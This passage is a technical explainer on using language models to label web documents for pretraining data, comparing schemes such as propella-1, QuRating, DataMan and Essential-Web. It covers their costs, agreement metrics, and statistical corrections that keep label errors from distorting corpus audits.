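The content integrity label is "fragment". "Mostly complete" would overstate how much remains, because half the steps are missing, including the ones for correcting the soil. "Severely degraded" is also wrong because the surviving text is readable. If the same text ended with the truncation marker, the annotator would have to disregard the cut and could label it "complete".

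The page's commercial bias is heavy because it dismisses alternatives, urges the reader to buy after every step, and gives more space to promotion than to instruction. It is not pure marketing, because a reader could follow the advice on sampling without buying anything. If each step ended with just one short recommendation, the page would be closer to the company blog in the rubric's example, and the label would be moderate.

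Information density is "thin" because the second and third sales paragraphs add almost nothing to the first, and the three together outweigh the instructions. An annotator who gave more weight to the instructions might choose "moderate".

Educational value is the hardest of the four to label. The page has no learning goals, and its steps come without examples or exercises, so the answer to the first two questions in the decision tree is no. The page does explain acid soil, so the answer to the third is yes and the label is basic. But the sales paragraphs trigger the cap, which would lower the label to minimal unless the numbered steps and list of requirements count as scaffolding. Basic seems the better label, since the rubric elsewhere treats steps with requirements as a sign of basic value, though another careful annotator could disagree.

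In the output of a propella-1 model, the four labels would appear among the other fields in this form:

```
"content_integrity":"fragment"
"information_density":"thin"
"educational_value":"basic"
"commercial_bias":"heavy"
```

A developer looking for instructions could find this page and see what is wrong with it, but the labels do not record which steps are missing or where the advertising occurs.

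### Turning comparisons into scores

Earlier schemes mostly gave texts numerical scores instead of named labels. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) chose four criteria: writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo two texts at a time and asked, for example, which had more educational value, rather than having it grade each text separately. Because the order of the texts can influence the answer, they asked in both orders, sampled several answers each time, and averaged the results into a confidence between 0 and 1.

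The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method from 1952, converts such comparisons into one rating per text. If texts A and B have ratings s_A and s_B, the probability that the judge prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A))).

Suppose the judge prefers B to A with 90% confidence. Then s_B − s_A = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the judge also prefers B to C with 73% confidence, B is about 1.0 above C. C is therefore about 1.2 above A, so the formula predicts that the judge would prefer C to A with about 77% confidence, even though it has never compared them.

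Wettig and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's judgements on 250,000 pairs of texts for each of four criteria and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training adjusts the model so that the differences between its ratings of two texts match GPT-3.5's judgements. Once trained, the model can rate a single text on all four criteria without comparing it to another. They used it to rate a corpus of 260 billion tokens, splitting each document into segments of up to 512 tokens and averaging the segments' ratings, weighted by length.

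Wettig and colleagues preferred pairwise comparisons because language models seemed better at comparing texts than at grading them. In a small test, they ranked ten documents by writing style and measured how well GPT-3.5 reproduced their order. The rank correlation was 0.79 when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded each document from 1 to 10. Ten documents and one criterion are not much evidence for a general rule, but they also cite research in psychology and education in which people judged more consistently by comparing.

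### Grading documents one at a time

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, went back to grading individual documents and tried to rely less on intuition when choosing criteria. They took the 2% of documents with the lowest perplexity and the 2% with the highest, which a language model predicts best and worst, and asked GPT-4 what might explain the extremes. After several rounds they had 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality, semantic density and topic focus, plus an overall score. GPT-4 then graded 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion and assigned each document to one of 15 subject domains. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these labels and used it to label 447 billion tokens.

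Peng and colleagues object to pairwise judgements partly because of the compute they require. Comparing every document with every other takes N(N − 1) comparisons for N documents, and by their count each comparison requires 40 predictions. The objection is fair for a full ranking, but pairwise methods don't need one, so the number of comparisons does not have to grow with the square of the number of documents. Wettig and colleagues used 250,000 pairs per criterion from a pool of 500,000 documents, and the trained model then rated each document separately. At 40 predictions per pair, that is still 10 million predictions per criterion, so grading documents directly takes much less compute.

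Their other objection is that a pairwise judge has to prefer one text even when people can hardly tell the two apart, as Peng and colleagues found with the three texts that QuRating placed highest for writing style. A grader can give all three the same mark. This is an advantage in an audit, where the aim is to count documents that meet a definition and small differences in rank do not help.

### Six schemes compared

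*Essential-Web v1.0* uses named labels, as propella-1 does. Three of its 12 categories identify a document's subject at increasing levels of detail, using a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey library system. Two come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning objectives, and two describe the type of page. The others are reasoning depth, education level, technical correctness, extraction errors and missing content. In each category, a document gets a main label and can get a second if two fit.

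Li and colleagues divided *CuraWeb*'s nine scores into four for expression (writing, coherence, completeness and logic), four for value (knowledge, education, practical helpfulness and reasoning) and one for safety. Meta-rater, a 2025 method, is mainly a way to combine scores. Idahl and colleagues describe it as adding four quality dimensions to existing signals and learning how much weight to give each.

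| Scheme | Properties | Type of label | Text labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| propella-1 | 18 | Named labels, several allowed for some properties; one free-text field | 3.0 billion documents in the first release, in English and 14 other European languages |
| QuRating | 4 | Continuous ratings from pairwise judgements | 260 billion tokens |
| DataMan | 14, plus subject domain | Grades from 1 to 5 | 447 billion tokens |
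| Meta-rater | 4 new, plus existing signals | Scores combined with learned weights | – |
| Essential-Web | 12 | Named labels with an optional second label | 23.6 billion English documents |
| CuraWeb | 9, plus subject domain | Grades from 0 to 3 (safety 0 or 1) | English web crawl of 39.1 billion documents before cleaning |

The number of properties in a scheme is a poor guide to what it can detect. QuRating and DataMan have no criterion for commercial influence or completeness. Essential-Web has a category for missing content, but its labels give the type of fault, not its severity. The vendor's page would probably be labelled "truncated snippets". Its page type could be "tutorial", with "product page" as the second label, which would record that the page is commercial but not how much the selling distorts it.

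CuraWeb would give the page a low grade for completeness. Its education scale assigns 0 both to text that is irrelevant to education and to text dominated by promotion, so a developer could not tell from a 0 whether the page teaches nothing or advertises too much. The propella-1 cap on educational value has a similar effect, but propella-1 also labels commercial bias separately, so a developer can see whether that lowered the score.

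### What names allow and what numbers allow

With named labels, developers can write conditions that other people can read and check. For example, they might select documents with analytical reasoning, little or no commercial bias and no personal information, and someone who disagrees with the selection can look up each definition. Names also suit properties whose values have no order, such as document type, since a legal document doesn't rank above or below a recipe. *Essential-Web v1.0* gives the example of a researcher who wants a chemistry corpus without advertisements or product listings, and who could specify it in under 15 minutes instead of training a new classifier.

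A single label can be very selective. In a sample of about 105 million documents, Essential-Web's label for mathematics caught 98% of the pages from a vetted list of mathematical sites while selecting 0.5% of the sample. A simple fastText classifier had to select 48% of the sample to catch as many. A more specialized classifier would do better, but each subject would need its own.

Names matter even more for an audit, because an audit reports how common something is, and readers need to know what was counted. A reader can test the claim that 12% of documents have heavy commercial bias by applying the rubric to a sample. The same check doesn't work for the claim that 12% have a Bradley–Terry rating above 1.3, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings, and adding 5 to every rating would fit the judgements equally well. The ratings rank documents by how much of a quality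 they have, but no particular rating marks the point at which a document has enough of it to be counted.

Numerical ratings are better than labels for choosing a fixed amount of text. If a developer can use 4% of a corpus and 10% is labelled "high", the label isn't enough to choose which documents to take. A continuous rating has few ties, so the developer can take exactly the top 4%. Ratings can also make some documents more likely to be chosen without excluding any. QuRating chooses documents with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the rating and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly ratings affect the choice. At a temperature of 2, a document rated two points above another is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen at each draw. Lower temperatures bring the selection closer to a strict ranking, and higher ones bring it closer to random choice. Developers can also sort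 text by rating, for instance to train a model on easier documents first.

Continuous scores also lose less information than labels near a category boundary. Two almost identical pages may fall on opposite sides of the line between moderate and heavy bias, so their labels exaggerate the difference. A good continuous score would be nearly the same for both.

DataMan and CuraWeb fall in between, because their grades are numbers with written definitions. Both schemes do arithmetic with these grades. DataMan's sampling formula includes a weight proportional to the grade, so a 4 counts twice as much as a 2. CuraWeb adds up its four value grades and drops documents with a total of 1 or less. The total then makes up 60% of a sampling weight, and a measure of diversity makes up the rest. The sum counts a step from 0 to 1 in knowledge the same as a step from 2 to 3 in reasoning. The definitions don't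 guarantee that these steps are equal, though the formula may still work well as a filter.

### From a long prompt to a small model

A large model can apply a rubric directly, but only to a sample. Peng and colleagues spent $13,858 labelling 35,700 documents with GPT-4, or about 39 cents each. At that price, 500 million documents would cost about $194 million. Models have changed since then, but all the schemes described in detail here use distillation instead.

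Idahl and colleagues had several frontier models label a sample of documents, using a prompt of about 14,000 tokens that included the full rubric and the required answer format. About 35% of the sample was English, and the rest covered 56 other languages, along with code, mathematics, and instructions and conversations written for later stages of training. Unfiltered web pages from the HPLT 3.0 crawl made up almost 40% of the sample, and documents discarded from the multilingual FineWeb-2 corpus made up another 6%. A model trained to label documents needs these examples because cleaned text contains few broken or worthless pages. The providers' content filters sometimes blocked problematic documents, so people labelled a small number by hand.

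Idahl and colleagues then fine-tuned three Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to produce the same labels. Training each model took a few hours on four H100 GPUs. Their prompt is only about 800 tokens long and lists the properties and permitted labels with brief descriptions, so the models must learn the detailed rules, including the decision tree and borderline cases, from training. General-purpose models without this training agreed less well with the reference labels when given only the short prompt.

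In the benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model used the short prompt and processed about 1,850 tokens of input per document, made up of about 800 tokens of instructions and 1,050 of document text. With the long prompt, the input would be about 15,000 tokens, or eight times as much. The short prompt saves less time than this ratio suggests, because serving software can process a shared prompt once and reuse the result. With this technique switched on, removing the prompt altogether made Essential-Web's labelling only 1.4 times as fast.

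Shortening the answers sped up labelling far more than using a smaller model did. The large annotator, with 32 billion parameters, labelled 1.4 documents per second on each GPU. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, using the same prompt and answer format, labelled 5.1, less than four times as many. Reducing the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 raised this to 50.9, and removing the prompt raised it to 70.3, fifty times the large model's rate. A model that outputs its labels directly, without writing any text, would have reached 189 documents per second. CuraWeb's annotator, with 300 million parameters, works this way.

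### Forcing valid labels

The propella-1 models do write text, about 145 tokens per document, so they could in principle misspell a label, invent a new one or leave a field out. Constrained decoding prevents this. A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

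p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), with the sum over all permitted tokens u.

Suppose, to simplify, that each label is a single token and the model has reached the field for commercial bias. It assigns a probability of 60% to "high", 30% to "heavy" and 10% to "moderate". "High" is not a label on this scale, so the software removes it and rescales the others to 75% for "heavy" and 25% for "moderate". With this filtering, every answer has permitted values in all 18 fields, and nobody has to check the format or repeat failed requests.

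The procedure guarantees valid labels, but they can still be wrong. It also forces the model to choose a label when the document gives no basis for one. Essential-Web has an "indeterminate" label for reasoning depth, technical correctness and several other categories, but none of the eleven ordered properties in propella-1 has an equivalent, so even a page of scrambled characters gets an audience level. These forced labels count towards prevalence in an audit unless the auditor first excludes documents with severely degraded content integrity.

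### Checking the cost

Idahl and colleagues measured speed on 5,000 documents and converted it into GPU-hours per million:

| Model | A100 | H100 | H100, 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.0 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 15.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 12.9 | 7.0 | – |

The smallest model has about a seventh of the parameters of the largest but is only about twice as fast. Its labels also agree less well with the reference labels, so the case for using it is fairly weak unless GPUs are very scarce.

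A much larger run provides a check on these figures. Idahl and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter model to label about 500 million documents from FineWeb-2 on 3,936 A100 GPUs, which took about 3.5 hours. The benchmark predicts

500 × 27.0 = 13,500 GPU-hours,

and the run used

3,936 × 3.5 = 13,776 GPU-hours.

The difference is 2%, well within the rounding of the reported figures, so the measured speed held for a run 100,000 times as large. It would not hold for every corpus. Most of the work is reading the input, so long PDFs would take more time per document than web pages.

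Labelling all 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X, or 3.8 GPU-hours per million documents. This agrees with the developers' description of the run as 512 GPUs for about a week, or 86,000 GPU-hours. The largest propella-1 model takes 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents at best, nearly three times as long. The GPUs differ, so the ratio is only approximate, but a gap is expected because Essential-Web's annotator has an eighth of the parameters, uses no prompt and writes about a third as many tokens. QuRating's four ratings took 520 H100-hours for 260 billion tokens, or about two hours per million passages of 1,024 tokens.

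These costs are large for a university group but small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If the labels are public, the documents only have to be labelled once, but anyone who wants a new property or a changed definition has to pay to label them again.

### The published labels

The first release of the propella-1 labels covers 3.0 billion documents. More than half of them (1.63 billion) come from FineWeb-2, in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish. Another 695 million come from HPLT 3.0, in German and Finnish, and 365 million from the FinePDFs collection, in 15 languages. The rest come from Nemotron-CC (156 million), Wikipedia, a set of synthetic texts, and a collection of openly licensed German text.

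OpenEuroLLM, a project in which European companies and research institutions develop open language models, hosts the dataset. At the end of May 2026, the project listed 5.89 billion rows, almost double the number in the original release. Each row in that release holds all 18 values for one document, with an identifier in place of the text. Users can therefore count labels on modest hardware without storing billions of pages, and they can find the text by matching the identifiers with their own copy of the corpus.

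The size of the first release is a poor guide to its coverage of English. About 40% of its labels are for German documents, and its English web pages come only from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Counts from that part can't be used to estimate how common a defect is in the rest of Nemotron-CC or on the English web. To compare Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers, Idahl and colleagues labelled a separate sample of 10,000 documents from each.

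## How far the labels can be trusted

The accuracy of every count made from the propella-1 labels depends on how well a small model applies the rubric. Idahl and colleagues tested this by comparing their models' labels with those of a much larger model, and other researchers have compared language models with people. Both kinds of test produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, and how to interpret it depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it.

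### Measuring agreement

For the eleven properties with ordered labels, Idahl and colleagues use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)²·O_ij / Σ (i − j)²·E_ij

Here O_ij is the share of documents that the reference annotator places at level i and the tested annotator at level j. E_ij is the share expected if both annotators assigned levels at random, each using every level as often as they actually do. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Because the formula squares the differences, an error of four levels counts sixteen times as much as an error of one.

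Suppose three annotators label four documents for commercial bias, from 0 (none) to 4 (pure marketing):

| | Labels | Exact matches | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference annotator | 0, 1, 2, 3 | – | – |
| Annotator A | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.93 |
| Annotator B | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 4 | −0.14 |
| Annotator C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.71 |

The average squared difference expected by chance is 3.5 in all three cases. The observed averages are 0.25, 4 and 1, so C's score is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. C scores this high without giving a single right label because its labels are always one level too high, which keeps the documents in the right order. This error would do no harm in a filter that keeps the least commercial half of a corpus, but in an audit, C would report that a quarter of the documents are pure marketing when none are.

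For the one yes-or-no property, whether the text identifies private individuals, the measure is F1:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the documents that both annotators flag, FP those that only the tested annotator flags, and FN those that only the reference annotator flags. Suppose the reference annotator flags 100 of 2,000 test documents as identifying someone. The tested annotator flags 80 of those and 95 of the other 1,900, so its F1 is 160/275, or 0.58. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 0.86 if the reference annotator had flagged half the test documents, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test set was flagged.

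Idahl and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU) to measure agreement on the five properties that allow several labels per document. IoU is the number of labels that both annotators gave a document, divided by the number that at least one of them gave. If the reference annotator gives a document two labels and the tested annotator gives only one of them, the score is 1/2. The scores are then averaged over all documents. IoU doesn't correct for chance agreement, so where most documents have the same label, an annotator can score well by always giving that label.

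### The propella-1 test

The test set has 3,000 documents. The reference annotator is Gemini-3-Pro, a frontier model from Google, which labelled them with its reasoning effort set to high. Idahl and colleagues leave out the one-sentence description and combine the other 17 properties into one score:

overall = (11/17)·(mean QWK) + (1/17)·F1 + (5/17)·(mean IoU)

The unweighted average of the 17 separate scores was 0.779 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.737 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.729 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With 8-bit arithmetic, the largest model rose to 0.783 and the middle one fell to 0.731. The gap between the two smaller models is hardly bigger than these changes, so there is little reason to prefer either of them based on this test.

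The largest model also agreed with Gemini-3-Pro more closely than Gemini-3-Flash or any open-weight model in the comparison did, even though those models all had the full rubric in their prompts. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to apply a long rubric much as a frontier model does.

The overall score of 0.779 averages three measures with different zero points, so it doesn't mean that 78% of the labels are correct. As annotator C shows, QWK can be high even when every label is wrong. One property could also score far below the average. If 16 of the properties scored 0.80, the last one would have scored 0.44.

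*Essential-Web v1.0* gives scores for each category, and they are very uneven. The developers compared their small annotator, and the large model whose labels it learned from, with two reference annotators, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random documents. Their measure is a variant of Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e the rate expected by chance. Each annotator may give two labels, and one label in common counts as agreement.

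| Category | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, broadest level | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Education level | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Extraction errors | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The average barely falls, but results get much worse for the two categories that record damage to the text, which are the closest counterparts to content integrity in propella-1. The larger propella-1 annotator may not share this weakness, but an overall average could not rule the weakness out.

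Part of the fall in κ comes from its formula. When nearly all documents have the same label, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is close to 1, and small changes in observed agreement (P_o) change κ a lot. For extraction errors, observed agreement fell from 0.93 to 0.79 while κ fell from 0.74 to 0.27. Disagreements still tripled, so the decline is real. For education level, κ fell even though observed agreement rose from 0.96 to 0.98.

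The gains are also somewhat suspect. On a separate set of science and technology documents, the small model's κ for technical correctness rose from 0.51 to 0.75, but chance agreement also rose, from 0.55 to 0.78. This suggests that the small model uses common labels more often than its teacher did, or gives a second label more often, which makes a match easier. An annotator that favours common labels will undercount rare ones, which are often the ones an audit is meant to find.

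### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between two annotators can be higher or lower than their accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 pages have heavy commercial bias, and the bias is well disguised in 8 of them. If the annotator and the reference annotator both miss those 8 and label the other pages correctly, every agreement measure is perfect, though each has found only 12 of the 20 biased pages. But if two annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

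Shared mistakes are the more likely problem here, because frontier models supplied nearly all the labels that the propella-1 models learned from. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement could hide errors that people would notice, and they cite evidence that language models favour text resembling their own. They do not say whether Gemini-3-Pro, the reference annotator, also helped label the training data. If it did, the test partly measures how well the small models copied it.

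### Comparisons with people

No one has published a comparison of propella-1 labels with human ones, but two studies of similar labels include people.

| | Essential-Web | Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,150 | 100 |
| People | Six, three per document | Three students per document |
| What they judged | Subject, page type, reasoning depth, education level | Educational value, from 0 to 5 |
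| Models compared | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Result | People agreed more with the models than with each other | People scored 0.77 points lower on average |

In the Essential-Web study, agreement between two people, measured by κ, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 and averaged 0.46. Agreement between a person and a model ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and averaged 0.64. The two models agreed with each other at 0.81. Each of the six people agreed more with either model than with any other person. The developers use this to justify using language models as reference annotators.

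The two models may agree with each other more than people do because they are good at the task or because they share a bias. The κ values help a little to distinguish these explanations. If people and models all aim at the same answer and make unrelated mistakes, the average κ between a person and a model should be roughly the geometric mean of the averages between people (0.46) and between models (0.81), which is √(0.46 × 0.81) = 0.61. The observed value is 0.64. If the models shared a large error that people avoid, they would agree with each other much more than this pattern predicts. So on these four categories, the models seem to judge text much as the human annotators do, but more consistently.

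This argument doesn't rule out errors that people and models share, such as being impressed by tidy formatting. It also doesn't cover the properties that matter most for finding faults, because nobody labelled commercial influence, completeness or correctness. The study left out the small model that labelled the corpus.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's annotators, master's students on a language-processing course, followed the FineWeb-Edu prompt and gave scores that averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. An error like this matters a great deal in an audit because it moves documents across every boundary on the scale in the same direction.

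But the 100 documents are far from typical. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose classifier scores changed most when a model rewrote them in Wikipedia style, then sampled to spread them evenly across the language model's scores. An even spread from 0 to 5 averages 2.5, while the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average for random FineWeb documents is 1.19. The sample therefore has unusually many high scores, and some of those are high only because the model overrated the page. People would score such pages lower even if the model were right on average across the web. The study shows that the model scores a set of difficult pages too high, but not whether or how much it inflates scores across the whole web. The paper also doesn't report how far the students agreed with one another, so it is hard to say how reliable the human scores are.

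### Other languages

Both human samples are in English, but propella-1 covers 57 languages. German, Spanish, French and Italian each make up about 4% of its training documents, Finnish and Swedish about 0.9% each, and Swahili 0.02%. Idahl and colleagues cite research showing that language models are more reliable judges in some languages than in others, and concede that their samples may be too small to detect such differences.

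If the 3,000 test documents were divided equally among the languages, each would have about 53. With 53 documents, an observed agreement of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The Finnish labels could be noticeably worse than the German ones without the test showing it, and the published labels cover tens of millions of Finnish documents.

### What errors do to a count

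To see how errors affect an audit, reduce a property to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a page has heavy commercial bias or worse. The annotator's sensitivity, Se, is the share of such pages that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of other pages that it correctly leaves alone. If π is the true prevalence, the audit will report

p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)·(1 − π).

Suppose 5% of pages have a property, and the annotator detects it with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the same error rates as in the F1 example. The annotator correctly flags 4% of the corpus (0.8 × 5%) and wrongly flags 4.75% (5% × 95%). The measured prevalence is therefore 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged pages are false positives.

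The size and direction of the error depend on how common the property is. If a model correctly flags 80% of the documents that have a property and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't, an audit reports 5% for a property that never occurs, 20% for one that 20% of documents have, and 42.5% for one that half of them have. The audit therefore overestimates rare faults and underestimates common ones. Labelling 500 million documents would remove practically all the sampling error, but the audit would still report 8.75% for a property that 5% of them have.

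Language models may also err in a particular direction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that these models tend to avoid extreme categories. A model that does this would place too few documents at both ends of the commercial-bias scale.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

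Here the correction gives (0.0875 − 0.05)/0.75 = 5%. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model marks answers as correct or incorrect.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates put into it. An auditor who assumed a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95 would get 7.5%, and one who assumed 0.92 would get 1%. The agreement scores above don't determine these rates, because many pairs of Se and Sp produce the same kappa or F1. An auditor could estimate the rates for every label from the 3,000 propella-1 test documents, but they would measure error relative to Gemini-3-Pro and would apply only to a corpus with a similar mix of documents.

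### False and hidden differences between corpora

Audits are often used to compare corpora, but labeling errors only partly cancel out in these comparisons, even when the error rates are the same for every corpus. With the rates above, corpora with true prevalences of 5% and 15% have measured prevalences of 8.75% and 16.25%. The order is right, but the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5 because it is multiplied by J = Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.75 here.

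When the error rates differ, an audit can report a difference that does not exist. Suppose heavy bias has a true prevalence of 5% in both German and Finnish text. The annotator's error rates are as before on German, but it flags Finnish pages more readily, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The audit then reports a prevalence of 8.75% for German and 13.75% for Finnish.

It can also miss a real difference. If the annotator flags text less readily in Finnish, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.98, a true Finnish prevalence of 11.6% also appears as 8.75%. The two languages then appear to have the same prevalence, although the share of heavily biased text is more than twice as high in Finnish.

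Error rates vary by language, and they could also vary by quality tier within a corpus. Commercial pages in a high tier are probably better written and better disguised than those in the lowest tier, so an annotator may miss a larger share of them. The audit would then make the high tier look cleaner than it is.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses the same problem in comparisons of two language models. It advises researchers to justify using one set of error rates for both models, and calls a large difference in J a strong warning against it. A small difference in J doesn't guarantee that shared error rates are safe, since J is 0.75 in both languages in the example of the false difference. The paper also warns that when two results are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

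### Correcting with a small human sample

A more direct remedy is to have people label a small random sample of the corpus and measure how far the model's count is off. In prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, the estimate is

π̂ = p̂ − (1/m)·Σ (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

where p̂ is the share that the model flags in the whole corpus, m is the number of documents that people have labelled, and Ŷ_j and Y_j are the model's and the person's answers for document j, each 0 or 1.

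Suppose people read 2,000 random documents and find heavy bias in 100, while the model flags 175 of the same documents. The model's count is too high by 75 in 2,000, or 3.75 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's rate of 8.75% gives 5%, without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the method works because the model's average on the sample has the same expected value as its average on the corpus, so its bias cancels. The sample must therefore be drawn at random from the corpus being audited, which rules out the 100 documents that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose for their difficulty.

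An improved version multiplies the model's contribution by a weight λ:

π̂ = (human share in the sample) + λ·(model's share in the corpus − model's share in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the model's labels. For a very large corpus, the best λ is the covariance between human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels, which is about 0.45 in this example.

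Chen and colleagues derive the variance of each method. Applied to the example, with 2,000 human labels and practically unlimited model labels, their formulas give these margins of error around the true 5%:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with rates estimated from the sample | ±1.35 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.04 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.96 |
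| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.78 |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and the table shows the same pattern. But the simple version of prediction-powered inference does worse here than ignoring the model's labels. When a model makes more false alarms than correct finds, its labels add more noise than information unless they get less weight.

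With the best weight, the 2,000 human labels are as informative as about 3,000 would be on their own. The gain is useful but modest for labels on 500 million documents, and Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels no method does better in large samples from the same data. The auditor can reduce the margin further by changing which documents people read. If people read 1,000 pages that the model flagged and 1,000 from the rest, and the auditor weights the two groups by their true sizes, the margin falls to ±0.65.

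Keeping the model's probabilities for all the labels, rather than only the most probable label, may also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this choice can affect the precision of a corrected estimate. The published propella-1 records contain only the chosen label, so a page labeled heavily biased with 51% probability looks the same as one labeled with 99% probability.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined statistical analyses that use language-model labels as data. Without correction, the labels led to a false positive, meaning an effect that was not there, in 30% to 38% of cases, although the tests were meant to allow 5%. Simply mixing in some human labels did not fix this, but one correction method brought the rate back to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, however, using only those labels gave the best balance between false positives and missed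 effects. This fits the table above, in which the model's labels add less than you would expect from their number.

Correction takes little work compared with labelling a whole corpus, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for it in Python and R. The human work grows with the number of comparisons, because each corpus or language needs its own sample. Six languages with 2,000 documents each would take 12,000 human labels per property. Even then, the estimated difference between two languages with prevalences near 5% would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. For much rarer properties, a random sample of this size is of little use because it contains too few examples.

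All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but in the Essential-Web study two people labelling the same documents reached an average κ of only 0.46. If 5% of pages are heavily biased, and annotators flag 90% of those and 3% of the rest, they will report 7.35%. Perfectly correcting the model's labels to match theirs would give the same wrong figure. More human labels would only narrow the margin of error around it, so an auditor would do better to spend some of the budget on training the annotators and settling their disagreements.

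## Whether the properties are really separate

The propella-1 models give each document 18 labels, but the information in these labels may overlap. If an annotator's favorable overall judgment of a page raises its ratings on every property, the labels repeat a single quality score. Idahl and colleagues required their properties to be "complementary, not redundant", but report no correlations between the properties.

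Labels for different properties can correlate because of the documents, the rubric or the annotator, and an auditor can learn about the web only from the correlations that come from the documents. Textbooks, for example, tend to be well written, dense and educational, so their labels on those properties should agree. A rubric can create a correlation by treating the same feature of a page as evidence for two properties. An annotator can create one through the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences each judgement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on this effect in human ratings from as early as 1920.

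The size of a correlation does not show what caused it. Suppose two properties are unrelated, but the annotator adds half of a general impression to each score. If the properties and the impression all have a variance of 1, the scores will have a correlation of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Random errors lower the correlation instead. If two scales measure the same thing, but half the variance in each is noise, their correlation is only 0.5. A low correlation may mean that the properties are separate or that the labels are unreliable.

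### Links in the propella-1 rubric

The most important link is between commercial bias and educational value. Heavy advertising usually limits educational value to "minimal" at most, and the definition of "minimal" also mentions a commercial focus.

Suppose 30% of heavily commercial pages and 30% of other pages explain enough to earn the label "basic" or better. If the cap applies to two thirds of those commercial pages, only 10% of commercial pages keep that label. In an audit, commercial pages would then appear a third as likely as other pages to teach anything, even though the true rates are equal in this example.

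If these labels suggest that commercial pages teach little, that finding comes partly from the rubric, though it might still be true. An auditor could relabel a sample with the cap and the definition's mention of commerce removed, to see how much of the difference remains. Comparing commercial bias with reasoning indicators would also help, because the rules for reasoning do not mention advertising.

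The rubric gives filler written to rank well in search results as an example of both "unacceptable" content quality and "thin" information density. Corrupted text similarly fails on both content integrity and content quality. This overlap does little harm in a filter, since most developers would want to remove such pages anyway. But an audit that reports both low quality and thin information may be counting one fault twice.

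### Two measures of overlap

Pearson correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. Suppose four pages score 0, 1, 2 and 3 for writing and 0, 2, 1 and 3 for coherence. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 5, so r is 0.8. The square of r, 0.64, is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other.

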